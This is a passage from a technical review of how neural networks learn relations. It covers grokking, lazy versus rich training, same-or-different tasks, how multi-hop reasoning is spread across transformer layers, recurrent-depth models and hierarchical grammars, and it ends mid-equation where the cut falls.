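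To find when a network learns a relation, researchers test it on unseen items at every checkpoint and record the training step at which its accuracy starts to rise. This shows when the network begins to answer correctly, but a probe on a middle layer, also tested on unseen items, might detect the relation earlier in training.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small datasets generated by simple rules, commonly modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. In some runs, accuracy on unseen examples rose from chance to perfect long after the network had fitted its training examples. This delayed generalization is called grokking, and it took more training on smaller datasets. In modular arithmetic, the unseen examples are new combinations of familiar numbers, so grokking there doesn't show that the network can handle numbers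 absent from training.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay by a change in how the network learns. In the lazy regime, the weights w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that the output for an input x is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The network can then only recombine features that its starting weights happened to provide. In the rich regime, training changes the features themselves to suit the task.

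Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking occurs when a network starts in the lazy regime, where its features barely change, and those features suit the task poorly. The dataset must also be large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but small enough that test error falls later than training error. In their main example, the target is the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. If each input has D numbers, a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to generalize, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. Between these two amounts, the network first fits the training examples with its starting features and generalizes badly. Later its weights turn toward the hidden direction, and test error falls.

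Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant makes training lazier. In this example, Kumar and colleagues found that a large constant lengthened the delay and a small one eliminated it. Changing the constant also eliminated grokking in a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) describes grokking as a special case of poor initialization in the lazy regime.

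Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute grokking to a mismatch in how training and test error vary with weight size. They induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. But Kumar and colleagues observed grokking while the weights grew and without any penalty on large weights, so shrinking weights can't explain every case. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as unresolved.

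The change from lazy to rich training can't explain every case either. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression, which has no internal features to learn. Still, the experiments with output scale show that the same task can have a long delay, a short one or none, so a late onset step is weak evidence that a relation is inherently hard to learn.

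### Memorize, then abstract

An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, measured a similar delay in pretrained language models. The models translated artificial sentences with an English-like grammar into a formal notation. Tasks A and B shared grammatical rules but used different words, so memorizing word combinations from task A would help little with task B.

Researchers trained a model on task A, then briefly on task B, and tested it on harder sentences from task B. The training examples from task B had at most two levels of nesting, while the test sentences had up to 12 levels or placed modifiers in new positions. Earlier work had shown that such examples alone don't teach the full grammar, so success on the test would have to draw on what the model had learned from task A.

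T5 is a language model with an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the answer. Training on task A raised the share of test sentences it translated exactly right from 18.7% to 71.9%. GPT-2's share rose from 8.0% to 47.9%. As a control, An and colleagues replaced task A with task C, which used the same words but reversed the order of the output rules. With task C, accuracy was only 16.0% for T5 and 8.1% for GPT-2, so the gain from task A came from the shared grammar.

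To find out when T5 learned the grammar, An and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps during training on task A. They tested each checkpoint on new sentences from task A, then trained a copy of it on task B and tested the copy on that task. Accuracy on task A reached 90% of its final level about 48,000 steps before accuracy on task B did. Transfer to task B fluctuated early in training and rose faster once the model had mostly mastered task A. They call this sequence "memorize-then-abstract".

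"Memorize" needs some qualification, because accuracy on task A was measured on sentences that were not in the training set. T5 had learned patterns that worked for new sentences made of familiar words, but such patterns can be of little use elsewhere. When versions of T5 and GPT-2 that started from random weights were trained on task A, they exceeded 98% accuracy on new task A sentences, but their accuracy on task B rose by only about 2 percentage points.

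The gap's length is less certain than its existence. The task B test used structures missing from the task B training examples, so part of the gap may exist because the test was harder. The 48,000 steps also exclude pretraining, when the model may have learned much of the grammar it needed.

An and colleagues also looked for the parts of T5 that stored the grammar. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens. They removed each of the 432 heads in turn and compared how much this hurt performance on the test sentences and on the task B training sentences. Only about a dozen heads mattered much more for the test sentences, and most of these were in the last layers of the encoder and the first layers of the decoder, near the middle of the network. Because this analysis used the trained model, it doesn't show whether those layers learned the grammar first.

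### A theory of same or different

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, worked out how the lazy and rich regimes affect the learning of same or different. Their network has one hidden layer and receives two symbols, z and z′, each a list of d random numbers. Its output is

f = (1 / (γ√d)) Σ a_i max(0, w_i · (z, z′)),

where w_i holds the weights into hidden unit i and a_i is the unit's output weight. The network answers "same" if f is positive. Its training pairs contain only L different symbols, and every test pair contains new ones.

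The constant γ controls how rich the training is. A larger γ shrinks the output, so the weights must change more to fit the data. Training is rich at γ = 1 and becomes lazy as γ approaches zero.

Four hidden units are enough for an approximate solution. Let s be the sum of the numbers in z, and t the sum of those in z′. The units receive s + t, −(s + t), s − t and t − s, and together they produce

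f = |s + t| − ρ|s − t|,

up to a constant factor, where ρ is the relative size of the output weights on the two difference units. When the symbols are the same, s = t, so f = 2|s| and the answer is correct. When they are different, the answer is correct with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is 50% for ρ = 1, 94% for ρ = 10, and approaches 100% as ρ grows.

In this solution, units that favour "same" apply equal weights to the two symbols, and units that favour "different" apply opposite weights. To see why training might find such weights, split a unit's weights into u for the first symbol and v for the second, and replace max(0, x) with x² to simplify the mathematics. The unit's average response is then |u + v|²/d to same pairs and (|u|² + |v|²)/d to different pairs. The gap between them is

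2u·v / d.

If the total size of the weights is fixed, the gap is largest when u = v and most negative when u = −v. These weights separate the two classes most on average. Tong and Pehlevan prove this for unlimited training symbols and fixed output weights. Earlier theory suggests that rich training tends to produce solutions that separate classes widely, but doesn't guarantee it here.

For a finite number of symbols and the original max(0, x), they approximate training as a random walk in which each example adds to or subtracts from a unit's weights. In this approximation, the two halves of the weights again become equal in units that favour "same" and opposite in units that favour "different". The output weights of the "different" units also become about 1.5 times as large as the others. For three or more training symbols, they estimate accuracy on unseen symbols as

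½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2)))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 91% for three symbols and 97% for five, whatever the value of d. The derivation is heuristic, but simulated networks closely matched it and developed the predicted weights.

A lazy network can't develop these weights, but it can use the fact that the sum of all the numbers in both symbols has twice the variance for same pairs as for different ones. Tong and Pehlevan prove that the error of a very wide lazy network is at most on the order of exp(−L/d²), so keeping this bound constant when d doubles requires four times as many training symbols (L). In simulations, the number of symbols lazy networks needed grew at about this rate and often reached hundreds or thousands, though the upper bound alone doesn't show that they need that many.

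These results concern the number of distinct symbols, not the number of training steps. Tong and Pehlevan trained each network well past the point where it fitted its training pairs, then recorded the highest test accuracy it had reached during training. The theory therefore helps explain whether a network will learn the relation from a given set of items, but it doesn't predict the training step at which learning the relation begins.

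### Orderings and exceptions

Some relations don't require a network to change its features. In transitive inference, a network learns that A > B and B > C, and has to infer that A > C. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, studied this task with one exception added, a trained pair that contradicts the order. Their model has fixed random features, as a network does in the lazy limit. They prove that it assigns each item j a rank r_j and produces the output

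- r_j − r_k for a pair it has not seen;
- m·y + (1 − m)(r_j − r_k) for a pair it was trained on.

Here y is the trained answer (1 or −1), and m lies between 0 and 1. When m is close to 1, the model reproduces every trained answer, including the exception, while judging unseen pairs by rank. Memorization and generalization can therefore coexist. But the exception also distorts the ranks, and with some settings the model memorized the exception but got other pairs wrong. Language models fine-tuned on similar orderings made the kinds of mistakes the theory predicts.

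These tests use new pairs of familiar items. The model would have no learned rank for an item it had never seen. Even with familiar items, fixed features don't suffice for every relation. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) tested transitive equivalence, in which A matches C if both match B. Lazy networks failed to generalize, while rich ones succeeded.

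### Same or different in images

Tong and Pehlevan tested their theory on images, again using a network with one hidden layer. In one task, the network compared two blocks of random black and white pixels placed anywhere in an image. Richer networks needed fewer training patterns to generalize to new patterns. The richest networks also stayed accurate as the image grew, while lazier networks got worse.

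A second task used pentominoes, shapes made of five joined squares, and counted two shapes as the same even if one was rotated. Richer networks again generalized from fewer shapes, though larger images reduced their accuracy somewhat. An earlier study had found that a similar network performed no better than chance unless its training was specially ordered. Tong and Pehlevan found that the special ordering was unnecessary when training was rich enough.

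The third task was to decide whether two CIFAR-100 photographs belonged to the same class, with test classes the network had never seen. A pretrained image network first converted the photographs into features. Richer training, which involves more feature learning, usually helped, but the richest network did worst, possibly because it overfitted the limited number of images.

Other studies used larger image networks. Tartaglini and colleagues confirmed earlier reports that convolutional networks trained from random weights fail on new examples of closed squiggles, and found that a vision transformer trained the same way fails too. They then started from networks already trained with CLIP, a method for matching images to captions. The table shows the CLIP-trained transformer's median accuracy on new items, in percent, after further training on one kind of item. Chance is 50%.

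| Further training on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs of objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The network trained on photographs was perfect on new photographs but at chance on squiggles. It had probably learned to compare colour and texture, which squiggles lack. Testing it only on new photographs would have suggested that it had learned the relation in general. Training on squiggles forced the network to compare shapes, which worked for all four kinds of item, though one of the five random seeds did much worse on the unfamiliar kinds.

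Without any further training of the network, linear probes on CLIP's features reached 80–100% accuracy on same or different, depending on the kind of item. Much of the learning needed for the task had therefore happened during CLIP's original training, and an onset step counted from the start of the same-or-different training would miss it.

*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* changed the training method instead. It trained convolutional networks from random weights on ten kinds of shape. With ordinary training, average accuracy on new examples stayed close to 50% for networks with two, four or six convolutional layers.

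The study then used meta-learning on the same images, divided into small episodes. In each episode, the network trained on 4 to 10 labelled images of one kind and was then tested on three others. The algorithm adjusted the network's starting weights to improve its answers after this training. This rewards features that carry over from one set of images to another, which memorized details rarely do.

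The meta-trained network with six convolutional layers was almost perfect on new examples of all ten kinds of shape, while the two-layer network stayed at chance on most of them. When one kind of shape was left out of training entirely, the six-layer network still reached about 95% accuracy on it, except for three difficult kinds. The practice images gave it help that the ordinary networks didn't have, so its success may partly reflect quick adaptation to each kind of shape.

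### Claims that an architecture cannot learn a relation

The same kinds of network that had failed succeeded once researchers changed the training method, the starting weights or the richness of training, so the failed training runs are not good evidence of a limit in the architecture.

A proved limit holds only under the proof's assumptions. For instance, no linear classifier can solve the two-bit problem, and networks can't generalize sameness to new items if each item has its own input unit. Geiger and colleagues therefore accept the experiments behind Gary Marcus's claim, from around 2000, that standard networks can't learn sameness, but they attribute the failures to how he coded the items.

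Building relations into an architecture can still be worthwhile. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) reviews networks whose later stages receive only comparisons between items, not the items themselves. In one experiment that trained networks on 5 of 100 objects and tested them on the other 95, only the network with this restriction generalized well. Webb and colleagues argue that such networks can learn relations from very few examples, as young children do, while standard networks may need thousands.

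Tong and Pehlevan's ordinary network also generalized from about five symbols, which suggests that rich training can provide some of the same efficiency. The results aren't directly comparable, because Tong and Pehlevan's task used random vectors as symbols and involved only one pair at a time. To test whether the special architecture is necessary, researchers would need to vary the richness of the standard networks' training on the same task.

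A small model's failure is also weak evidence that larger models of the same type will fail. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) tested vision-language models on samples that shared only their number of objects, such as three red squares and three blue triangles. In all three model families, larger models matched samples by this relation more often than smaller ones, by 30 to 73 percentage points.

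## How are chains of relations spread across a transformer's layers?

In small transformers trained on chains of relations, lower layers follow the first relations and higher layers the later ones. The models don't always learn these steps in that order. Researchers disagree about whether large pretrained models use more layers for longer chains. All of these experiments test what a model computes in a single pass through its layers, before it generates any text.

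### Why the intermediate person comes first

Suppose a model has learned that Bob's father is Carl and that Carl's mother is Ruth, and it has to complete the sentence "The mother of Bob's father is" in one forward pass. The sentence doesn't mention Carl, but the model learned Ruth's name as the answer to a question about Carl, so its weights can supply "Ruth" only when they receive activations that represent Carl and the relation "mother". Only later stages of the network can use those activations, so Carl has to appear at a lower layer than Ruth. Researchers call each relation in the chain a hop, and the person in the middle, here Carl, the bridge entity.

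A model that writes out its reasoning avoids this constraint. Once it has written "Carl", the next pass can look up Carl's mother from the first layer onward.

A model that has memorized that Bob's grandmother is Ruth can name her without first identifying Carl, the bridge entity. Researchers therefore test models on new combinations of facts and look for the bridge entity inside the network.

### Planning in school mathematics

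Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers from random weights on synthetic school math problems. Each problem states, in random order, how some quantities depend on others, and the model writes out a solution. For example, given X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, a solution for Y should compute X and Y but skip E.

The models almost never computed an unnecessary quantity on ordinary test problems. To do this, a model has to work out which quantities matter before it writes the first line, by tracing the dependencies back from the question. To probe for the result, Ye and colleagues added the name of a quantity to the end of the problem and fitted a linear classifier to predict whether the solution needed it. They also fitted a small adjustment to the input embeddings, so the probe was only nearly linear. The probe was right about 95% of the time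 or more on ordinary problems, and did much better than the same probe on an untrained network.

They then grouped the necessary quantities by their distance from the question, from 1 to 8 steps. In a 20-layer model, probes on early layers did best on quantities close to the question. Probes on later layers were more accurate and could also identify distant quantities. We would expect this pattern if the network traces the dependencies a little further at each layer. The right answer in this test was always "necessary", so the scores measure how many necessary quantities the probes found, but not how many unnecessary ones they wrongly flagged.

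Deeper models also solved more problems. Ye and colleagues compared a wide 4-layer model with a narrow 20-layer model that had about half as many weights. Both trained on problems with up to 21 operations. On test problems with 32 operations, the 4-layer model solved 27% and the 20-layer model 87%. Most of the benefit came from the first four extra layers. Average accuracy over all tests was about 70% with 4 layers, 91% with 8 and 94% with 20.

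Ye and colleagues say one layer may be able to perform several steps of planning, so they don't conclude that t steps need t layers. They add that a model would need less depth if the solutions it was trained on spelled out the backward reasoning.

### One lookup after another

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) studied chains of relations without arithmetic. They invented 500 people connected by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". They trained a 12-layer model with GPT-2's design, starting from random weights, on every individual fact ("Jennifer's instructor is Robert") and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test questions combined the same facts in new ways.

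They trained linear probes on a model that had learned to answer four-hop questions. At each layer and token, the probes predicted each of the four people along the chain, where random guessing would be right 1% of the time. Only the last token before the answer consistently carried information about all four.

Activation patching then showed that the model used this information. Yao and colleagues replaced the activations at that last token with those from a question whose chain differed by only one person. Changing the first person affected the answer most at layer 1 and hardly at all at higher layers. Changing the second person mattered mainly at layers 2 and 3, and changing the third or fourth mattered at later layers still. The network apparently stops using each person once it has found the next.

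### How many layers a chain needs

If each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, longer chains should need more layers. Yao and colleagues tested this with shallower models on a smaller set of 250 people and 10 relations. They gave each model enough training questions for a 12-layer model to succeed. The table shows percent accuracy on new questions.

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
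|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

The smallest model to pass 90% had three layers for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops, so each extra hop took about one extra layer. But all models received the same amount of training, regardless of depth. A shallow model that failed may have been unable to represent the solution, or may only have needed more data or steps to learn it.

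Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L. In their questions, the relations come before the starting person's name, so the activations for the relations can't depend on the name. Only the last four tokens have access to both. At each layer, each of the H attention heads passes each of these tokens a vector of d numbers with p bits per number. Everything the last tokens receive about the relations must therefore fit into 4LHdp bits. For a suitable set of relations, chains of length k can produce at least (3/2)^k different mappings from starting person to answer, and distinguishing these takes more than k/2 bits. It follows that

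L ≥ k / (8pdH).

The proof assumes that the starting person doesn't affect which tokens the attention heads read from, and it is not known whether the bound holds without this assumption. The bound is also very weak in practice. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads and 768 units, so with 16-bit numbers the denominator is about 1.2 million, and the minimum depth for a four-hop question is a tiny fraction of one layer. The theorem shows that the required depth must eventually increase as chains get longer, but the evidence for about one layer per hop comes from the experiments.

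### Data and the order of training

Longer chains also needed far more training questions. The next table shows how many were enough for 80% accuracy on the larger set of people. The last column shows results for curriculum learning, in which training began with two-hop questions and added longer ones in stages.

| Hops | Possible questions | Enough without a curriculum | Enough with a curriculum |
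|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | not applicable |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

Without a curriculum, the number of training questions the model needed grew tenfold with each added hop. The number of possible questions grew twentyfold, so the share the model had to see fell from 50% to 25% and then 12.5%. These figures are rough, since Yao and colleagues tried only a few dataset sizes, none smaller than 20,000 questions. The model needed more questions mainly because each hop added more ways to combine relations. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 four-hop questions were enough.

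Models trained on more data also learned in fewer steps. A model trained on 400,000 three-hop questions reached 100% accuracy by step 5,000, when a model trained on 200,000 was still at about 10%.

The curriculum helped because of the order of its questions. When the same two-hop and three-hop questions were mixed in from the start, the model still needed 2 million four-hop questions. To find out why, Yao and colleagues repeated the patching experiment every thousand training steps. Without a curriculum, the effects of the first three people in the chain all appeared at around step 17,000, each in its own layers. With a curriculum, the first person's effect appeared in the first stage of training, and the second and third people's effects appeared in later stages.

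The order of hops across layers therefore doesn't determine the order in which the network learns them. However, patching measures each person's effect on the final answer, so it can't detect a first hop that the network already computes but doesn't yet use. Probes at every checkpoint could have shown whether the first person was readable before step 17,000.

### A second hop that forms during grokking

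In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tracked a network's internal computation through training. They trained an 8-layer transformer on 40,000 single facts about 2,000 invented entities, along with many two-hop facts. Each two-hop question had three tokens, such as "Bob", "father" and "mother", and the model had to produce the final entity.

The model fitted over 99% of its training examples within about 14,000 steps, but up to that point its accuracy on unseen two-hop questions had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, a clear case of grokking.

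Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and patching to trace the finished solution. By layer 5, the lower layers have retrieved the bridge entity, Carl, and stored it at the token "father". The relation "mother" is also readable at its own token in layer 5. Layers 5 to 8 then combine Carl and "mother" to produce Ruth.

At the start of grokking, patching the activations that held Carl barely affected the answer. The effect grew much stronger during grokking. Carl was readable throughout, while "mother" became easier to read at layer 5. Wang and colleagues conclude that grokking mainly formed the second hop, in the upper layers. Before that, the model had probably memorized a direct link from the whole question to its answer.

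Being able to read Carl early is weaker evidence of a first hop than it may seem. The activations after "Bob, father" can't depend on later tokens, so they are the same whether or not "mother" follows. To recall the single fact, the model has to output "Carl" at this point. The logit lens would therefore show Carl there even in a model that never chains facts.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They gave every entity a first and a last name, each shared with other entities. After "Bob, father", the model has to output only the father's first name, but it needs both names to identify him for the second hop. During grokking, linear probes at layer 5 predicted the last name with steadily increasing accuracy, eventually reaching 100%. The network thus stored more about the bridge entity as it learned to use it.

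Wang and colleagues explain the transition by how much each solution has to store. With nine two-hop facts for every single fact, memorization requires storing ten items per single fact. The chained solution requires at most two, one copy of each fact in the lower layers and one in the upper layers. Training penalizes large weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, a stronger penalty and a higher ratio of two-hop to single facts each sped up grokking. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on unseen questions before it had finished fitting its training examples, so generalization was no longer delayed.

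### Facts that the model has seen only singly

Wang and colleagues excluded 5% of the single facts from all two-hop training examples. The model learned these facts but couldn't chain them. Accuracy on two-hop questions made from them was still zero after 2 million steps.

The model fails on these questions because it needs a copy of the second fact in its upper layers as well as its lower ones. Suppose "Carl's mother is Ruth" appeared in training only as a single fact. The lower layers store it, which is all that training requires. The upper layers have separate weights and store only facts that served as second hops in training. When the model has to name the mother of Bob's father, layer 5 encodes Carl as usual, but the upper layers have not stored who his mother is. Wang and colleagues confirmed that layer 5 correctly encoded both the bridge entity and the second relation in these failed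 questions.

They tested the explanation by making the last four layers use the same weights as the first four, so that both halves of the network had access to the same facts. The model then learned to chain facts it had seen only individually, but much later than it learned to chain the others. Making an ordinary model larger reduced the number of training steps but didn't let it chain these facts.

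The limit doesn't apply to every question that involves two facts. In another task, the model had to compare two entities, for instance by age. It looked up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, then compared them in the upper layers. Because both lookups happened in the lower layers, one copy of each fact was enough, and the model could compare entities whose ages it had seen only as individual facts. Comparison also required grokking, so a long delay before the model learns a relation doesn't predict how widely that relation will apply.

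### Do grokked and non-grokked models use the same path?

In a follow-up study, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether the long training produces a better model. They used the same kind of data, but with transformers that share weights across layers. In the basic run, the model fitted its training examples by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, the logit lens began to reveal the right bridge entity for facts that the model had seen only individually. The model did not use these entities reliably until after step 1,000,000.

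In another run, each of these facts also appeared in two-hop training questions, as both a first and a second hop. The model then answered new combinations correctly within 300,000 steps, and the bridge entity was readable for every correct answer. He and colleagues conclude that grokked and non-grokked models follow the same path. They think the path forms early for well-practised facts, and grokking gradually connects the remaining facts to it.

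They also trained a model on extra questions that used the facts only as second hops. Its accuracy rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but it worked differently, and the bridge entity wasn't readable in its middle layers. A learning curve alone is therefore not enough to determine which solution a network has found.

The evidence that the paths are the same is that the same entities can be read in the same order, which is weaker than getting matching results from interventions. The logit lens can miss an entity that the network stores in a different form from the one it uses for output. But the models also differed when He and colleagues taught them 2,000 new facts and asked two-hop questions about those facts. Models with a readable bridge entity could often use a new fact as the first hop immediately, while the model without one couldn't combine new facts with old ones.

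Even the better models failed when the new fact was the second hop, although they had found the right bridge entity. Shared weights therefore don't guarantee that a model can use every fact at every point in a chain. The models probably failed because the bridge entity has a different form when it comes from an earlier layer than when it comes from the input, and a model has to learn to look up each fact from both forms.

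### Large pretrained models

The models above were trained almost entirely on chains of relations. Large language models learn from ordinary text, where multi-hop questions are rare, and it is less clear that they spread such chains across their layers.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B. When they skipped a layer in the second half of the model, the prediction of the current token got worse, but predictions of later tokens hardly changed. From about the middle of the model, logit lens predictions also became increasingly similar to the model's final prediction. They conclude that the later layers mostly refine the next-token prediction and do little to produce intermediate results for further use.

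They then tested whether harder problems use later layers by measuring how much skipping each layer affected the processing of later tokens. Their depth score is the centre of mass of these effects across the layers. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of hops in questions from MQuAKE, a collection of multi-hop factual questions. There were 20 examples at each level.

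Curth, Lawrence and colleagues reached a partly different conclusion in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), which used family stories. A two-hop story might say that Michael has a son, John, and that John has a sister, Elizabeth. The model then has to complete the story by identifying Elizabeth as Michael's "daughter". The stories had 2 to 10 hops, and every answer was a single token. The researchers tested five families of pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters.

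In most of the smaller models, the logit lens began to show correct answers at about the same layer for all story lengths. In several of the largest, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers appeared several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. This is modest evidence that long chains take more layers. However, the models were also more accurate on short stories, and an accuracy curve that ends higher can become visible at an earlier layer even if both curves start rising at the same one.

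Curth and colleagues used patching to get evidence that doesn't depend on when answers become readable. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", then restored the original activations at one layer and token to see whether the original answer returned. In longer stories, information about the changed word generally began spreading to other tokens at an earlier layer. In longer stories about siblings, it also reached the final token at an earlier layer on average, but this didn't hold in stories with more varied relations.

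The two studies can disagree partly because they measure different things. The depth score rises only if the model relies more on later layers, whereas Curth and colleagues found that longer chains started in earlier layers. Suppose a model uses layers 11 to 40 equally for a short chain and layers 7 to 40 equally for a long one. It uses four more layers for the long chain, but its depth score falls from 25.5 to 23.5.

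The depth score also counts only effects on later tokens. In Yao and colleagues' models, all the hops took place at the last token before the answer, so the score could miss much of the computation there. Curth and colleagues looked at the token that produces the answer, and suspect that averaging over many tokens hid such differences in earlier studies. The tasks also differ, because the family stories state every fact in the text, while MQuAKE requires the model to recall facts from its weights.

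The effect became clearer when Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models further on 1,000 family stories. When they updated all the weights, correct answers to longer stories appeared at later layers, especially in larger models. When they made only small adjustments to the attention weights, answers appeared at about the same layer for every length. Patching showed, however, that both kinds of model spread the exchange of information over more layers for longer chains. The lightly adjusted models stayed accurate on stories with 11 to 15 hops and kept their general language ability, while the fully retrained ones lost both. The fully retrained models may have lost accuracy on these longer stories because they already used all their layers for the lengths in training.

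Csordás and colleagues found that transformers trained from random weights on mathematics used more layers for later steps of a calculation, but further training of a Llama model mostly didn't produce this pattern. So transformers can solve chains layer by layer, and training on chains makes this more likely. The best evidence from general-purpose models points to a small effect in some of the larger ones.

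### Using the same layers again

A recurrent-depth transformer passes its activations through the same block of layers several times. A 4-layer block run R times performs as many layer computations in sequence as a 4R-layer network, but has only 4 layers of weights. Every pass can use any fact stored in those weights, so the model should not need a second copy of it.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this on two-hop questions made from facts that the model had seen only separately. More passes through the same weights made the 4-layer model learn faster. It failed completely with one pass, learned to answer the questions after about 7,000 epochs with two passes, and did so after about 2,000 with four. The four-pass model also needed fewer hours of computing, even though each training step took longer.

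An ordinary 8-layer transformer never answered these questions correctly, even though it applies as many layers as the 4-layer recurrent model does in two passes, so depth alone doesn't explain the recurrent model's success. The logit lens showed the correct bridge entity in both models, but only the recurrent one completed the second hop. The recurrent model learned in three stages. It first fitted the training examples, then generalized to new combinations of facts it had practised combining. Only after its accuracy on those combinations was nearly perfect did it begin to chain facts it had seen only on their own.

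Kohli and colleagues also trained models on progressively longer chains, adding a hop whenever accuracy passed 95%. Models with six passes learned chains of up to 13 hops, and models with eight passes learned chains of up to 16, which is about two layer computations per hop. When the number of passes varied during training, the model took more than 1.3 million steps to master four hops, but fewer than about 8,000 steps for each further hop. Most of the training time evidently went into learning a procedure that the model could repeat.

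Running more passes after training extended this procedure to longer chains. A model trained with eight passes on chains of up to 12 hops could then answer questions with up to 19 hops. But too many passes made the answers worse. As passes were added, the gap in score between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer grew and then shrank, and its peak was lower for longer chains.

### Answers that are readable before the model gives them

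During the long wait before four hops, something relevant may develop in the network before its answers improve. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, looked for signs of this in small recurrent-depth models. One model received its questions as strings of arbitrary symbols and another as English-like sentences. After learning two hops, the symbol model took 70 epochs to learn three, while the sentence model took 13,055. The sentence model then learned four hops in only 8 more epochs, although it had never answered more than 3 of 40 four-hop test questions correctly during those 13,055 epochs.

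Lam-Muir fitted linear probes to questions that a model had not yet answered correctly, to test whether the probes could pick the right answer out of 40. The table shows the probes' accuracy, in percent, at a position just before the answer. The frequency baseline is the accuracy a probe could achieve from answer frequencies alone.

| Questions | Trained model | Untrained model | Frequency baseline | Chance |
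|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 5.6 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Symbols | 10.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

The probe could therefore read a little information about the answer before the model could give it. For sentences, the probe beat the frequency baseline by less than one percentage point. In both cases, it never correctly predicted about half of the 40 possible answers. The activations may only narrow down the candidates, and there is no evidence that the model uses this information.

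Lam-Muir also planned to repeat the probe at successive checkpoints to see whether the signal grows during the long wait before the model answers correctly, which would show progress not yet visible in its answers. But a question leaves the test as soon as the model answers it correctly. About 9% of questions left between one checkpoint and the next, so a change in probe accuracy could have come from the changing set of questions. The set couldn't be held fixed, because even across two successive checkpoints, the questions that stayed unanswered didn't include at least two examples of every answer. Probing all questions at every checkpoint would keep the set constant, but the result would mix answers the model can already give with those it can't.

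## Do layers learn a hierarchy one level at a time?

A network may learn the levels of a hierarchy together or in sequence, depending on what it has to predict and on whether we count training examples or training steps. In studies using artificial grammars with known levels, every level becomes learnable at the same training-set size when the network learns from class labels. A network that learns from unlabelled strings usually needs more examples for higher levels, so it learns the lower levels first.

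### An artificial grammar with known levels

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the random hierarchy model. Here "model" means a recipe for generating data, not a network. A class label expands into a short string of hidden symbols, each of these expands into symbols of the level below, and so on down to a string of visible symbols. Five numbers describe the grammar:

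- n_c, the number of classes;
- v, the number of different symbols at each level;
- s, the number of symbols in each expansion;
- m, the number of equally likely expansions that each class or symbol has;
- L, the number of levels of expansion.

The rules are drawn at random once and then stay fixed. No two symbols share an expansion, so the visible string always determines the class. Different expansions of the same symbol are synonyms.

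A grammar with n_c = 2, v = 3, s = 2, m = 2 and L = 2 is small enough to write out:

| Class or hidden symbol | Expansions |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | XY or YZ |
| Class 2 | YX or ZZ |
| X | ab or bc |
| Y | aa or cb |
| Z | ba or cc |

To generate a string of class 1, we might choose XY, then expand X into ab and Y into cb, which gives abcb. The network receives only this string and, in supervised training, its class. In general, a visible string has d = s^L symbols and each class has m^((d−1)/(s−1)) strings. In this example, a string has 4 symbols and each class has 8 strings.

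The hierarchy is not an abstract relation like "same". The pairs ab and bc are synonyms only because of a random rule, so a network can't infer that they are synonyms without training on bc. The grammar tests how networks build complex features from simple ones, but not whether they can apply a relation to new items.

### Swapping synonyms

If a layer encodes the hidden symbol X and nothing else about a pair, its activations should stay the same when ab replaces bc. Cagnetta and colleagues used this as a test. A level-1 swap replaces pairs of visible symbols with synonyms, for example turning abcb into bcaa. A level-2 swap replaces pairs of hidden symbols, for example XY with YZ, which might turn abcb into aacc. Neither swap changes the class. The sensitivity of layer k to swaps at level l is

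S_k,l = ⟨|f_k(x) − f_k(P_l x)|²⟩ / ⟨|f_k(x) − f_k(y)|²⟩,

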